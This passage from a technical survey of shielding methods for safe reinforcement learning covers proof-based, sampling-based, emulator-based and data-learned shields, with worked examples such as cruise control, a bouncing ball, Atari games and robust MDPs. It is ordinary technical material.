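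The proof allows for a position error of at most ε. In the braking example, this means subtracting ε from the measured gap. If the detector can be off by 1 metre, the car may accelerate only when the measured gap is at least 43.8 metres.

In the cruise-control task, an unshielded PPO agent took 13,983 unsafe actions during training. The shielded agent took none and reached a final reward of 967, compared with 529 for the unshielded agent. In three other tasks, the unshielded agents took between 3,733 and 7,500 unsafe actions, while the shielded agents again took none and earned similar rewards. One of these tasks gives the agent an incentive to crash, because hitting an obstacle creates new items that it can collect for reward.

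The guarantee fails if the detector's error ever exceeds ε. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but they used simple drawings with a few known objects rather than camera images. Their method also leaves out the model monitor, so it would not detect a car that behaves differently from its model.

### Proofs with adjustable bounds

Feng and colleagues prove safety for a range of possible bounds on an unknown quantity and tighten the bounds while the system runs, so the shield doesn't have to keep using the worst-case bounds.

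Suppose a train brakes at 5 metres per second squared on level track, and an unknown constant slope reduces this by at most 2. At first, the shield can count on a braking rate of only 3, so stopping from 20 metres per second takes 66.7 metres. Now suppose the train measures the effect of the slope n times, with independent normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. With probability 1 − ε, the true effect is at most

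average measurement + z · σ/√n,

where z is about 4.75 for ε = 10⁻⁶. If 25 measurements average 0 and σ = 0.5, the upper bound is about 0.48. The shield can then count on a braking rate of 4.52, which shortens the stopping distance to about 44 metres.

If the slope varies, a measurement from another point is less informative. Feng and colleagues assume that the effect of the slope changes by at most k per metre, and add a margin of k times the distance from the measurement. Averaging over more measurements reduces the noise but may include points farther away. The agent can learn how to make this trade-off, because a poor choice only makes the shield stricter.

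Each new estimate could be wrong, so its ε is subtracted from a fixed safety budget. Once the budget is used up, the bounds no longer change. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the initial budget, however long it lasts. To prevent cherry-picking, the agent has to choose which measurements to combine without knowing their values, and it may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

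Before deployment, the designer must prove that:

- the invariant implies safety, and every permitted action preserves it
- at least one permitted action exists in every state that satisfies the invariant
- tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one
- the rules for calculating new bounds are valid

The second proof also yields a fallback controller, which takes over when the agent proposes an unsafe action. For the train, this controller applies the brakes fully. The four case studies required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X found 27 of them automatically or with trivial hints, and an experienced user could complete each of the other five in less than an hour.

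The next table gives each agent's results, averaged over three training runs. The fixed shield works like justified speculative control and never tightens its bounds.

| Task | Return without shield | Return with fixed shield | Return with adaptive shield | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a fixed hilly route | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varying, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
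| Train on varying, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shielded agent crashed. The adaptive shield recovered most of the return lost with the fixed one. In the bridge task, the fixed shield prevented the robot from learning to cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. Shielding took at most 15% of the training time.

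In every task except the fixed route, the budget was 10⁻⁷ per episode, so the risk over 10,000 episodes was at most 0.001. These figures depend on the form of the equations, the limit k and the assumed distribution of the measurement errors. If real sensor errors were larger or correlated, the calculated bounds could be wrong far more often.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The idea of protecting a complex controller with a simpler one is older than these methods. Crenshaw (2008) traces the Simplex architecture to Lui Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In this architecture, a high-performance controller runs the system most of the time, and a decision module switches to a simple, trusted controller when continuing could lead to a violation. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe.

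In the traditional design, engineers must be able to trust both the fallback controller and the decision module. Mehmood and colleagues (2021) propose a version that also treats the fallback controller as a black box. The fallback controller supplies a sequence of commands, which the decision module checks at run time and stores for later use. If a new sequence is bad, the module can reject it and continue with the one it stored earlier.

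Model predictive shielding also moves much of the work to run time. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, calls a state recoverable if the fallback controller can safely bring the system from there to a known safe set within N steps. At each step, the shield simulates the learned action, then simulates the fallback controller to check whether the resulting state is recoverable. If it is, the shield accepts the learned action. Otherwise it uses the fallback controller.

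For the car, the fallback controller brakes, and the safe set contains the states where the car is at rest. In the simulation, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 43 metres can accelerate for 0.1 seconds and still stop in time. Braking takes about 4 seconds, or 41 control periods, so with N = 30 the shield would reject this safe action. A smaller N makes the shield stricter but saves computation, because the time per decision grows linearly with N.

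The safety proof is by induction. If the current state is recoverable, either the learned action leads to another recoverable state or the shield uses the fallback controller, which by definition keeps the system recoverable.

The methods differ in what engineers must prove before the system runs:

| Method | What engineers must prove in advance | What happens at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Justified speculative control | the permitted actions preserve an invariant of one model | two monitors evaluate formulas |
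| Learning with several models | the same for each candidate model | the program discards contradicted models |
| Adjustable bounds | the same for every valid bound, plus the rules for updating bounds | measurements tighten the bounds |
| Traditional Simplex | the fallback controller is safe from a region of states, and the switch happens before the system leaves it | the decision module watches the edge of the region |
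| Model predictive shielding | the fallback controller can keep the system in a safe set forever | a simulation checks whether the system can return to that set |

The last proof is trivial for a stationary car but harder for a pole balanced on a moving cart, because the pole falls over at the slightest disturbance. Bastani used a standard linear controller and computed a region in which it provably balances the pole. Outside this region, a separately trained neural network steers the cart and pole back toward it. This network does not have to be proved correct, because the simulation checks each recovery and a poor network only makes the shield stricter.

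In the experiment, the cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of vertical. Bastani trained the policy on runs of 200 steps. Over that length, the policy was safe even without a shield, and the cart traveled less far with one. When the runs lasted 1,000 steps, the share of safe states fell to nearly zero without the shield but stayed at 100% with it. Bastani approximated the equations of motion with polynomials to compute the safe region, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the simulated system.

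This method also assumes accurate sensors and exactly known, deterministic motion. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends it to random motion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) requires recovery only with high probability, to allow for disturbances and sensor noise. It uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate an unknown function and how uncertain the estimate is. Feng and colleagues object that safety guarantees from such models rest on assumptions that are almost impossible to check by experiment.

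A fallback controller that only brakes can also prevent the agent from learning its task. A robot that stops in front of every obstacle stays safe but doesn't learn to drive around them. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a planner that searches a few steps ahead for action sequences that lead only to recoverable states. It picks the sequence with the highest expected reward, using the learner's estimates for rewards beyond those steps. If it finds no such sequence, the ordinary fallback controller takes over.

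On 13 benchmarks, this version overrode the learner 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, and its returns were 29% higher after training. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the reward lost during recovery shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon gets longer. Planning time grows exponentially with the horizon, but they report that a fairly short horizon is enough in practice.

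## A bouncing ball: shields for continuous states by gridding and sampling

The proofs for adaptive cruise control need an invariant, such as "the car can still brake in time", and for many systems nobody knows a suitable one. Engineers can instead divide the continuous state space into finitely many cells and solve a safety game on the cells, as for the water tank. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to hybrid systems with random behavior. Its main example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing.

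The ball's state consists of its height p and velocity v. It starts at rest, 7 to 10 metres above the ground. Each bounce reverses its velocity and preserves a random 85% to 97% of its speed. Every 0.1 seconds, the player either hits the ball downward or does nothing. A hit has no effect below 4 metres. The ball counts as dead when it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at no more than 1 metre per second. Each hit carries a penalty of 1, so the agent should hit as rarely as possible over 120 seconds. An agent trained with a penalty of 1,000 for a dead ball needed about 48 hits per run but was still not safe.

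### From states to cells

The grid divides heights and velocities into equal rectangles. In the game, an action leads from one cell to another if it can take some state in the first cell to some state in the second. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield for this game also keeps the original system safe. As with the water tank's wider bands, larger cells make the shield stricter, and if they are too large, no cell is safe.

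The difficult part is finding out which cells an action can lead to. For the ball, this is a question about polynomials, which an algorithm can answer, though it may take doubly exponential time. If the equations of motion contain functions such as sine, the problem becomes undecidable. Brorholt and colleagues therefore estimate the answer by simulation:

1. They place n evenly spaced sample points per dimension in the cell, which makes n² points for the ball.
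2. From each point, they simulate the action for 0.1 seconds.
3. They record the cells in which the simulations end.

For random events, the method uses the worst case when it is known. For the ball, this is the greatest loss of speed at a bounce. Otherwise, the method treats the random quantity as another dimension to sample.

### What the samples can miss

This example uses cells of 1 metre by 1 metre per second, far coarser than those in the experiments. A ball that is 3 to 4 metres up and rising at 10 to 11 metres per second is too low to hit. If it starts at height p with velocity v, then after 0.1 seconds its height is p + 0.1v − 0.049 and its velocity is v − 0.981. Simulations from the four corners of this cell end in four different cells. But a ball that starts just below 4 metres and rises at 10.7 metres per second ends up at about 5.02 metres and 9.72 metres per second, in a fifth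 cell that none of the corner simulations reach. Sampling four points per dimension is enough to find this fifth cell.

A missed cell makes the shield unsound because the game then lacks a move that the real environment can make, as in the water tank example when the model underestimated the inflow. If the ball can't be saved from the missed cell, the shield may allow an action that leads there.

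Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested their shields statistically. They ran a randomly acting agent for a million episodes under each shield, because a trained agent might avoid danger by itself and hardly test the shield. For comparison, they built another shield with JuliaReach, a program that computes a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state.

| Cells | How the transitions were found | Computation time | Result |
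|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 2 samples per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 900,000 | 4 samples per dimension | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 900,000 | 16 samples per dimension | 11 min | no unsafe run |
| 3.6 million | 2 samples per dimension | 17 min | no unsafe run |
| 3.6 million | 4 samples per dimension | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 s | 24.5 hours | no shield for the starting states |
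| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 s | 41 hours | safe by construction |

JuliaReach's sets can include states that the ball never reaches, which is the opposite of the error that sampling makes. On the coarser grid, JuliaReach could not show that a safe strategy exists. On the finer grid, its shield largely matched the sampled one but was slightly stricter.

If a million runs produce no failures, we can be 99% confident that the probability of failure is at most about five in a million per run. The paper gives this limit for its other test systems but gives one in a million for the ball, which would take about five million runs without a failure to establish. The limit applies only to the random agent. A trained agent could enter a gap in the shield far more often if the gap lay on the way to a high reward.

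One of the other systems, a circuit that raises a voltage from 10 to 15 volts, shows that passing a test does not prove that a shield is safe. On a grid of 310,000 cells, two samples per dimension produced a shield, and the test found no unsafe run. With three or four samples per dimension, the program found transitions that the earlier samples had missed, and these left no safe strategy from the initial state. A finer grid solved the problem.

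### How the grid grows

A grid with n cells in each of d dimensions has nᵈ cells. With 100 cells per dimension, two dimensions give 10,000 cells, four give 100 million and six give a trillion. Halving the cell width for the ball quadruples the number of cells, from 900,000 to 3.6 million. The number of samples per cell also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Taking four samples per dimension gives 16 per cell for the ball, so the finer grid needs about 115 million simulations for the two actions. The slowest computation, for an industrial oil pump, took more than five hours with 1.1 million cells.

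A limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, enlarges the game further, because Cano and colleagues' shield then has to store the last three positions.

### Shielding during training or only afterwards

Brorholt and colleagues also compared agents trained with a shield, which they call pre-shielded, to agents given one only after training, which they call post-shielded. Elsewhere in the field, a "post-shield" can also correct actions during training.

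In the cruise-control task, the car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The post-shielded agent had a cost of 11,371 when the shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. Choosing the replacements to minimize cost reduced this to 10,768 but raised interventions per run from 13.5 to 17.4. The pre-shielded agent's cost was only 6,912. An agent that trains without a shield may build its strategy around actions that the shield later forbids, and choosing better replacements can't fix that.

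### Better coordinates

A grid can be much smaller if its lines follow the system's motion. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, replace the ball's height with its mechanical energy, which for a mass of 1 kilogram is

E = 9.81p + v²/2.

Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air and changes only at a bounce or a hit. It also determines whether the player can still save the ball. With less than 9.81 × 4 ≈ 39.2 joules, the ball can never reach 4 metres again, so the player can't hit it again. This limit is the straight line E = 39.2 in the new coordinates, whereas in the original coordinates it is the curve p = 4 − v²/19.62, which a rectangular grid can only approximate with many small steps.

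The new grid needs 650 cells instead of 520,000, and its shield took 1.3 seconds to compute. The paper compares this with 19 minutes, but that was the time for an earlier grid of 3.6 million cells. An earlier grid of 900,000 cells took about two minutes, so the speedup is large but smaller than the paper suggests.

The program computes transitions in the new coordinates by converting each sample point to height and velocity, running the usual simulation and converting the result back. Brorholt and colleagues prove that any choice of coordinates preserves safety if the transitions are exact. A poor choice only makes the shield stricter. For example, energy and height don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling, and a grid in these coordinates has no safe cells.

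Finding good coordinates usually takes knowledge of the system. For a satellite circling a center and avoiding obstacles, using angle and radius as coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computation from 161 seconds to 10. For a pole balanced on a cart, the researchers knew of no useful conserved quantity. They solved the game on a coarse grid for only three steps, fitted a cubic polynomial to the resulting boundary and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400.

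Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) turned the sampling method into a fully automatic tool in *Uppaal Coshy*. On a grid of 1.43 million cells, the tool computed the ball's shield in 218 seconds. It then merged neighboring cells that allow the same actions into 2,972 rectangles, which makes the shield easier to store on an embedded device. An agent trained under this shield hit the ball about 35 times per run, and none of 10,000 test runs was unsafe. Without a shield or a penalty, the agent learned never to hit the ball, and every run was unsafe.

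The automated tool may miss rare events because it draws random outcomes from their distribution instead of testing the worst case. For systems with a lot of randomness, the researchers repeated each simulation 20 times. The user also has to decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe, for instance when the ball falls faster than 13 metres per second. If it counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast. Counting it as safe makes the shield more permissive, but the game then no longer checks what happens outside the grid.

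### Rules about real numbers

A different approach puts real numbers into the specification. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for Real*, start from the hardware shields that correct a system's outputs without a model of its environment. In one example, the relative error μ in a car engine's air-fuel ratio must satisfy |μ| < 0.2 in one mode and |μ| < 0.02 after a switch to another. An ordinary shield treats these two conditions as unrelated true-or-false variables, so it may output "not below 0.2, but below 0.02", which no number satisfies.

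Their method finds such impossible combinations in advance and removes them from the shield's options in the game. It also removes faulty inputs that can't occur, so the shield needn't handle them. At run time, the shield first selects which conditions should hold, then computes a number that satisfies them and stays close to the signal's recent average. In tests on seven applications, including driving and blood glucose control, computing a shield took at most 1.15 seconds and each correction took less than half a millisecond.

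Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, generalize this. LTL modulo theories is LTL with statements about numbers or other data in place of simple true-or-false variables. Their example is

G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x)),

where the environment chooses x and the agent then chooses y. Suppose x is 5 and then 10. At the second step, y must be greater than 9 and at most 10. If x and y are integers and the agent proposes 11, the shield has to change it to 10.

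A shield exists only if the formula is realizable, which means that some strategy for choosing y satisfies it whatever the environment does. This formula is realizable because y = 10 always works. Realizability can depend on whether the variables are real numbers or integers. If the last condition were y < x instead of y ≤ x, the agent could always choose 9.5 with real numbers, but with integers the same inputs, 5 and then 10, would leave it without a valid choice.

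Rodríguez and colleagues reduce the problem to ordinary LTL by sorting the environment's infinitely many inputs into classes that leave the agent the same options. The integer example has three classes: x ≥ 10, x = 9 and x < 9. The last two differ because when x = 9, every integer y is either above 9 or at most x, but when x = 8, the choice y = 9 is neither. Existing software can then solve the game over these classes, and at run time a solver turns the result back into a number, for example the safe value closest to the agent's proposal. The method works for any theory, such as linear arithmetic, that has an algorithm for deciding formulas of the form "there are values such that for all other values…". On 13 specifications from Wu and colleagues, computing the corrected number took 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 for the older method.

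### Continuous actions

The gridding methods above assume a short list of actions, because the program has to try each one in every cell. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), uses LTL modulo theories for robots whose speed and turning rate can take any value in a range. Before deployment, a program checks that a safe action exists for every possible sensor reading and every state of the shield's memory. At run time, the shield replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one.

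Rules that refer to earlier values can make this check undecidable. Kim and colleagues prove that it stays decidable if the current state and action determine the next values that matter for safety, as in a deterministic model. This lets them forbid a robot from revisiting a region within a fixed number of steps, so that it doesn't drive in circles. In their navigation task, an unshielded robot without a map reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. They report that the shield ensured safety without lowering the success rate.

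A rule can pass the realizability check and still be wrong. To illustrate the method, Kim and colleagues consider an agent that moves from x to x + a and must never go below zero. They encode this as "if x < 1, then a is not below −1". Over the real numbers this rule is too weak, because a step of −1 from 0.5 leads to −0.5. The correct rule is x + a ≥ 0, but both rules pass the check, since standing still satisfies either one. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) covers the opposite case, a specification for which no shield exists.

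Recent work on continuous actions mostly checks or corrects the proposed action instead of solving a game on a grid. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) computes all the states a drone could reach with a proposed action. The shield accepts the action if these states avoid every obstacle and lie within a backward reachable set computed from the drone's current state. Otherwise, a replacement controller takes over. The safety argument is inductive, so it requires the drone to be safe at launch.

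*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses control barrier functions, which measure how far a system is from violating a constraint and limit how quickly an action may reduce that margin. Its rules are in signal temporal logic, which adds real-valued signals and time limits to LTL. The agent can therefore learn while meeting requirements such as recharging periodically or reaching a moving target whose path it doesn't know in advance.

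In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a learned function predicts whether the system will stay safe over the next H steps, and the shield changes the action only as much as that prediction requires. This method uses neither a grid nor hand-written constraints, but the shield is only as reliable as the learned function. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) keeps the grid, and its guarantees cover only finite sets of actions and, for continuous states, few dimensions. It suggests that an optimization program could search a continuous range of actions instead of trying actions one by one, but the number of grid cells would still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

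## Environments without a given model: shields learned from data

The shield for the bouncing ball came from sampled simulations, but the researchers had written the simulator and knew its equations. Often nobody has such a model. The rules of an old video game exist only as machine code, and a robot's wheels may slip by an amount that no one has measured. Researchers then have to build the shield from a copy of the game's program or from data about what happened when an agent acted.

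The guarantees of such shields range from a bound on the risk of a whole run to none. Those that learn from data also have to protect the agent in its first episodes, before there are any data, which is a problem that a hand-made model avoids.

### Searching ahead in an emulator

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) checked 42 safety properties on 31 Atari games. They needed only an emulator, a program that imitates the original game console. Some properties are general, such as not losing a life, while others concern a single game, such as not overheating the gun in Assault or not stepping out of bounds in Double Dunk. For each property, they wrote a small program that uses the score, the number of lives and the colors of certain pixels to label a moment of the game safe or unsafe.

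The emulator and the trained agents are deterministic, so the only variation came from how long each game idled before the agent took over. There were 30 possible idle times, so one run for each covered every possible outcome. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 properties held for every agent. Every agent overheated the gun in Assault, although an agent can always prevent this by not firing.

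The shield tries out moves in the emulator before the agent makes them. At each step, it does the following:

1. It simulates the agent's own choices for the next H steps.
2. If nothing unsafe happens, it lets the agent act.
3. Otherwise, it goes back and tries other sequences of actions until it finds a safe one, starting with the first moves that the agent ranks highest.
4. If no sequence of H steps is safe, it lets the agent do what it wanted.

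With n actions, there are up to nᴴ action sequences of H steps. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so a search over five steps may have to check 18⁵ ≈ 1.9 million sequences. It usually checks far fewer, because the agent's own plan is safe in most states.

The full version of the paper tested this shield with H = 5 on two trained agents, using 43 properties. Without any retraining, both agents satisfied every property that depends only on the last few moves. But in every run, one agent still violated 26 of the 43 properties and the other violated 21. In Bowling, for example, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins, too early for the search to prevent the miss. A larger H would let the shield look further ahead, but the computation required grows exponentially with H.

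The guarantee therefore covers only the next H steps. The agent avoids a violation within them if it can, but it may enter a state that makes one unavoidable at step H + 1. Bastani's model predictive shielding prevents this by requiring each simulation to end in a known safe set, but nobody has such a set for an Atari game.

The emulator is exact from the start, so this shield could protect an untrained agent as well as a trained one. But the experiments covered only trained agents, and Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, considered the method too unwieldy to use during training. The method also cannot be used on a physical robot, because a robot cannot try five moves and then be restored to its exact earlier state.

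### Sampling futures from a learned simulator

If there is no emulator to copy, a neural network called a world model can learn to imitate the environment. It compresses what the agent has seen into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* introduced shielding with world models in 2021 under the name latent shielding. Its method doesn't need a model in advance, but it lacks the formal guarantees of earlier shields.

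Goodall and Belardinelli extended the idea. Their method needs someone to label states as safe or unsafe, but no description of how the environment works. It trains a world model called DreamerV3, a task policy that pursues reward and a safe policy that only tries to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield checks it as follows:

1. It starts the world model in the current latent state, takes the proposed action and then follows the task policy for 15 simulated steps.
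2. It adds up the predicted costs of the simulated states, where a violation costs a fixed amount C and later costs count for less. Another network, the safety critic, estimates the costs that would follow after step 15.
3. It counts the simulation as safe if the total is lower than the cost of a single violation 30 steps ahead.
4. It repeats this 512 times and accepts the action if at least 99% of the simulations are safe, which means at least 507 of them. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the action.

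The PAC-MAN shield calculated risk assuming the agent would act as safely as possible after the current move. This shield calculates the risk of what the agent would actually do next, so a reckless agent triggers it earlier than a careful one in the same state.

Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million steps each. For comparison, they included an agent that used the same world model with an adjustable penalty instead of a shield.

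| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with penalty | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
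| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by between 21% in Enduro and 97% in Kung-Fu Master. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. In Enduro, two agents with neither a world model nor a shield had fewer violations than the shielded agent. In Seaquest, the shielded agent still had 40,147 violations, or one every 250 steps. The shield built by Alshiekh and colleagues allowed no violations in Seaquest, but it had fewer rules to enforce and direct access to the simulator.

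### How errors in a learned model add up

Two kinds of error affect the sampled risk. The first comes from using a finite number of simulations. By Hoeffding's inequality, m independent samples estimate a probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The experiments used m = 512 and ε = 0.09. If the simulator were exact, this would give a confidence of about 99.95%.

The second error comes from the world model. Goodall and Belardinelli measure it by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment assign to any event in the next step. Suppose this distance is at most 0.01 in every state. The real and simulated runs can then be matched so that they agree at each step with probability at least 0.99. They agree for all 20 steps with probability at least 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the model error changes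 the 20-step risk by at most about 0.18. The usual bound multiplies the error per step by the number of steps, which gives 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

If a robot has a 1% chance of falling at every step and the model misses this, the predicted risk of a fall over 20 steps is 0, but the true risk is 0.18. More simulations would not help, because they would all use the same faulty model.

Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem for learned models therefore requires a per-step error of at most ε/n over n steps. With ε = 0.09 and 30 steps, the limit is 0.003. The theorem also requires four times as many samples as the formula above, and with only 512 samples its confidence drops to about 75%. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that requiring such accuracy in every state is a strong assumption. Training DreamerV3 reduces the error, but the method does not verify that the error is small enough.

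The assumption is certainly false in the first episodes, because the world model, the safety critic and the safe policy all start untrained. Goodall and Belardinelli write that there are few guarantees early in training, and suggest starting with recorded or expert data. A good existing fallback, such as braking a car, can replace the learned safe policy. In their later work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, the policy trains on samples from the learned model, where it can explore without restrictions because violations there do no harm.

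### Inferring a finite machine from past runs

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn a model of the kind that the water tank's shield used, a finite-state machine. They can then solve an ordinary safety game on it. While the agent trains, their program repeats four steps:

1. It records every episode as a sequence of actions and labels, such as "moved east, safe" or "moved south, fell".
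2. It arranges all the episodes in a tree with one state for each history seen so far.
3. It merges states that appear to behave in the same way, which turns the tree into a smaller machine.
4. It combines this machine with the safety automaton, solves the game and gives the agent the new shield.

Merging states lets the shield block actions the agent has never tried. Suppose a robot reaches a cell next to a cliff by going north and then east, moves south and falls. Later it reaches the same cell by going east and then north. The tree has a separate state for each route. If the robot's other experiences from the two states match, the program merges the states, and the shield blocks moving south after either route.

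The standard merging algorithm, RPNI, merges two states unless the data contradict the merge. With only a few episodes there are hardly any contradictions, so RPNI merges states that are different and makes harmless actions look dangerous. Waga and colleagues merge two states only if they share a long enough sequence of steps in the data. The required length is greater when episodes are short, as they tend to be early in training.

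Waga and colleagues treat actions with no data as safe. The ordinary game would block these actions, since it contains no move that keeps the agent safe, and the agent could then never explore. This reverses the rule for the water tank, whose model had to include everything that might happen. A machine built from a few episodes leaves out most of what might happen, so the shield blocks almost nothing at first and the agent has to experience some violations before it can do better.

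The safety guarantee holds only in the limit, as the agent collects more data. If the learned machine covers all the behavior of the real system, the shield is safe for the same reason as the water tank's. The data will eventually be sufficient if the agent keeps trying every allowed action and the episodes are long enough to reach every state, but no theorem gives the number of episodes needed. The system must also be deterministic once the actions of the agent and the environment are known, so in the water tank the shield has to observe how much water flowed in and out.

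Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 training runs each. They compared it with an unshielded agent and with safe padding, an earlier method that learns an MDP without merging states. The new shield had the fewest episodes with undesired behavior in all seven tasks. In a racing game, it had 77% fewer than the unshielded agent and 70% fewer than safe padding. The improvement was smaller on a 5 × 5 grid with a second robot that moved at random, where the new shield averaged 5,623 such episodes, compared with 6,996 for the unshielded agent and 7,322 for safe padding.

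After training, the controllers were usually as good or better. In a taxi task, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%. But on the grid, that share fell from 80% to 73% and the average reward dropped from 0.37 to 0.07, which Waga and colleagues suspect happened because the merging also blocked useful actions. Rebuilding the shield added up to two and a half hours to a training run.

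### The cost of confidence

A guarantee that holds after a known amount of data requires statistics. Suppose an action has two possible results, and a designer wants to know the probability of each to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality asks for

ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 38,005

trials of that one action in that one state.

The number of trials grows slowly as the required confidence rises. A model with 1,000 states and four actions has 4,000 such probabilities. For all 4,000 estimates to be right at once with 99.9% confidence, each one may be wrong with probability at most 0.001/4,000. This roughly doubles the number of trials per estimate, to about 79,500, for a total of about 318 million.

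Halving the error takes four times as many trials. Estimating the risk over 20 steps to within 0.01 requires an error of 0.0005 per step, which takes about 15 million trials for each action in each state. Actions with more than two possible outcomes also need more data. For a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, Goodall and Belardinelli's bound gives about 1.7 million samples for a total variation distance of 0.01.

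Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety. The Clopper-Pearson interval is much tighter because it uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. If 757 trials produce no failures, the upper end of the 99.9% interval is 0.01. More trials would lower this bound but never bring it to zero, so data alone cannot prove that a failure is impossible.

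### Planning for the worst probabilities in a range

A shield can also work with imprecise estimates if it takes their imprecision into account. An interval MDP is an MDP in which each transition probability is known only to lie within a range. It is a special case of a robust MDP, which assigns a set of possible probability distributions to each action. The risk in such a model is the result of a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks the worst distribution in the set:

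x(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′) · x(s′),

with x(s) = 1 if s is bad.

Suppose a robot considers crossing a wet floor near a staircase. The numbers are invented.

| Next state | Estimated probability | Range | Lowest risk from there | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Edge of the stairs | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Fallen | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

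To find the worst case, a program starts with the lowest probability in each range. These add up to 0.77. It adds the remaining 0.23 to the most dangerous state until that state reaches the top of its range, then to the next most dangerous one. The estimated risk is 0.06 + 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.096, but the worst-case risk is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.16. If the limit is 0.1, a shield that uses the estimates allows the crossing, but a robust shield blocks it.

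*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines this calculation with the risk allowance from the section on the five-state decision problem. The weighted average of the allowances for the next states must stay within the current allowance for every distribution in the set, instead of only for one known distribution. The method also lets the adversary change the probabilities each time the agent returns to a state. The probabilities on a real floor would not change this way, so the method is somewhat stricter than necessary.

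The ranges are Clopper-Pearson intervals, computed from sampled transitions before training starts. If they all contain the true probabilities, every policy that complies with the shield keeps the risk of a run within its bound. The experiments set the confidence that this condition holds to 95%. Unlike the risk bound, which applies to each run, the 95% applies once to the whole data set, so if the data are misleading, the shield may be too lenient in every run.

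Handling transitions that never appeared in the data requires a further assumption. Either the designer knows which transitions are possible, or every possible transition is known to have a probability of at least p. For example, if p = 0.05 and the lower ends of the probability ranges for the observed next states add up to more than 0.95, the remaining probability is less than 0.05, which is too little for another possible next state.

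The experiments used two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid with bombs and PAC-MAN, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. For comparison, the researchers also built shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. These often allowed high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required safety level. The robust shields met it wherever they existed. With too few samples they sometimes didn't exist, as in a slippery version of PAC-MAN, because the probability ranges were so wide that no policy was safe in the worst case.

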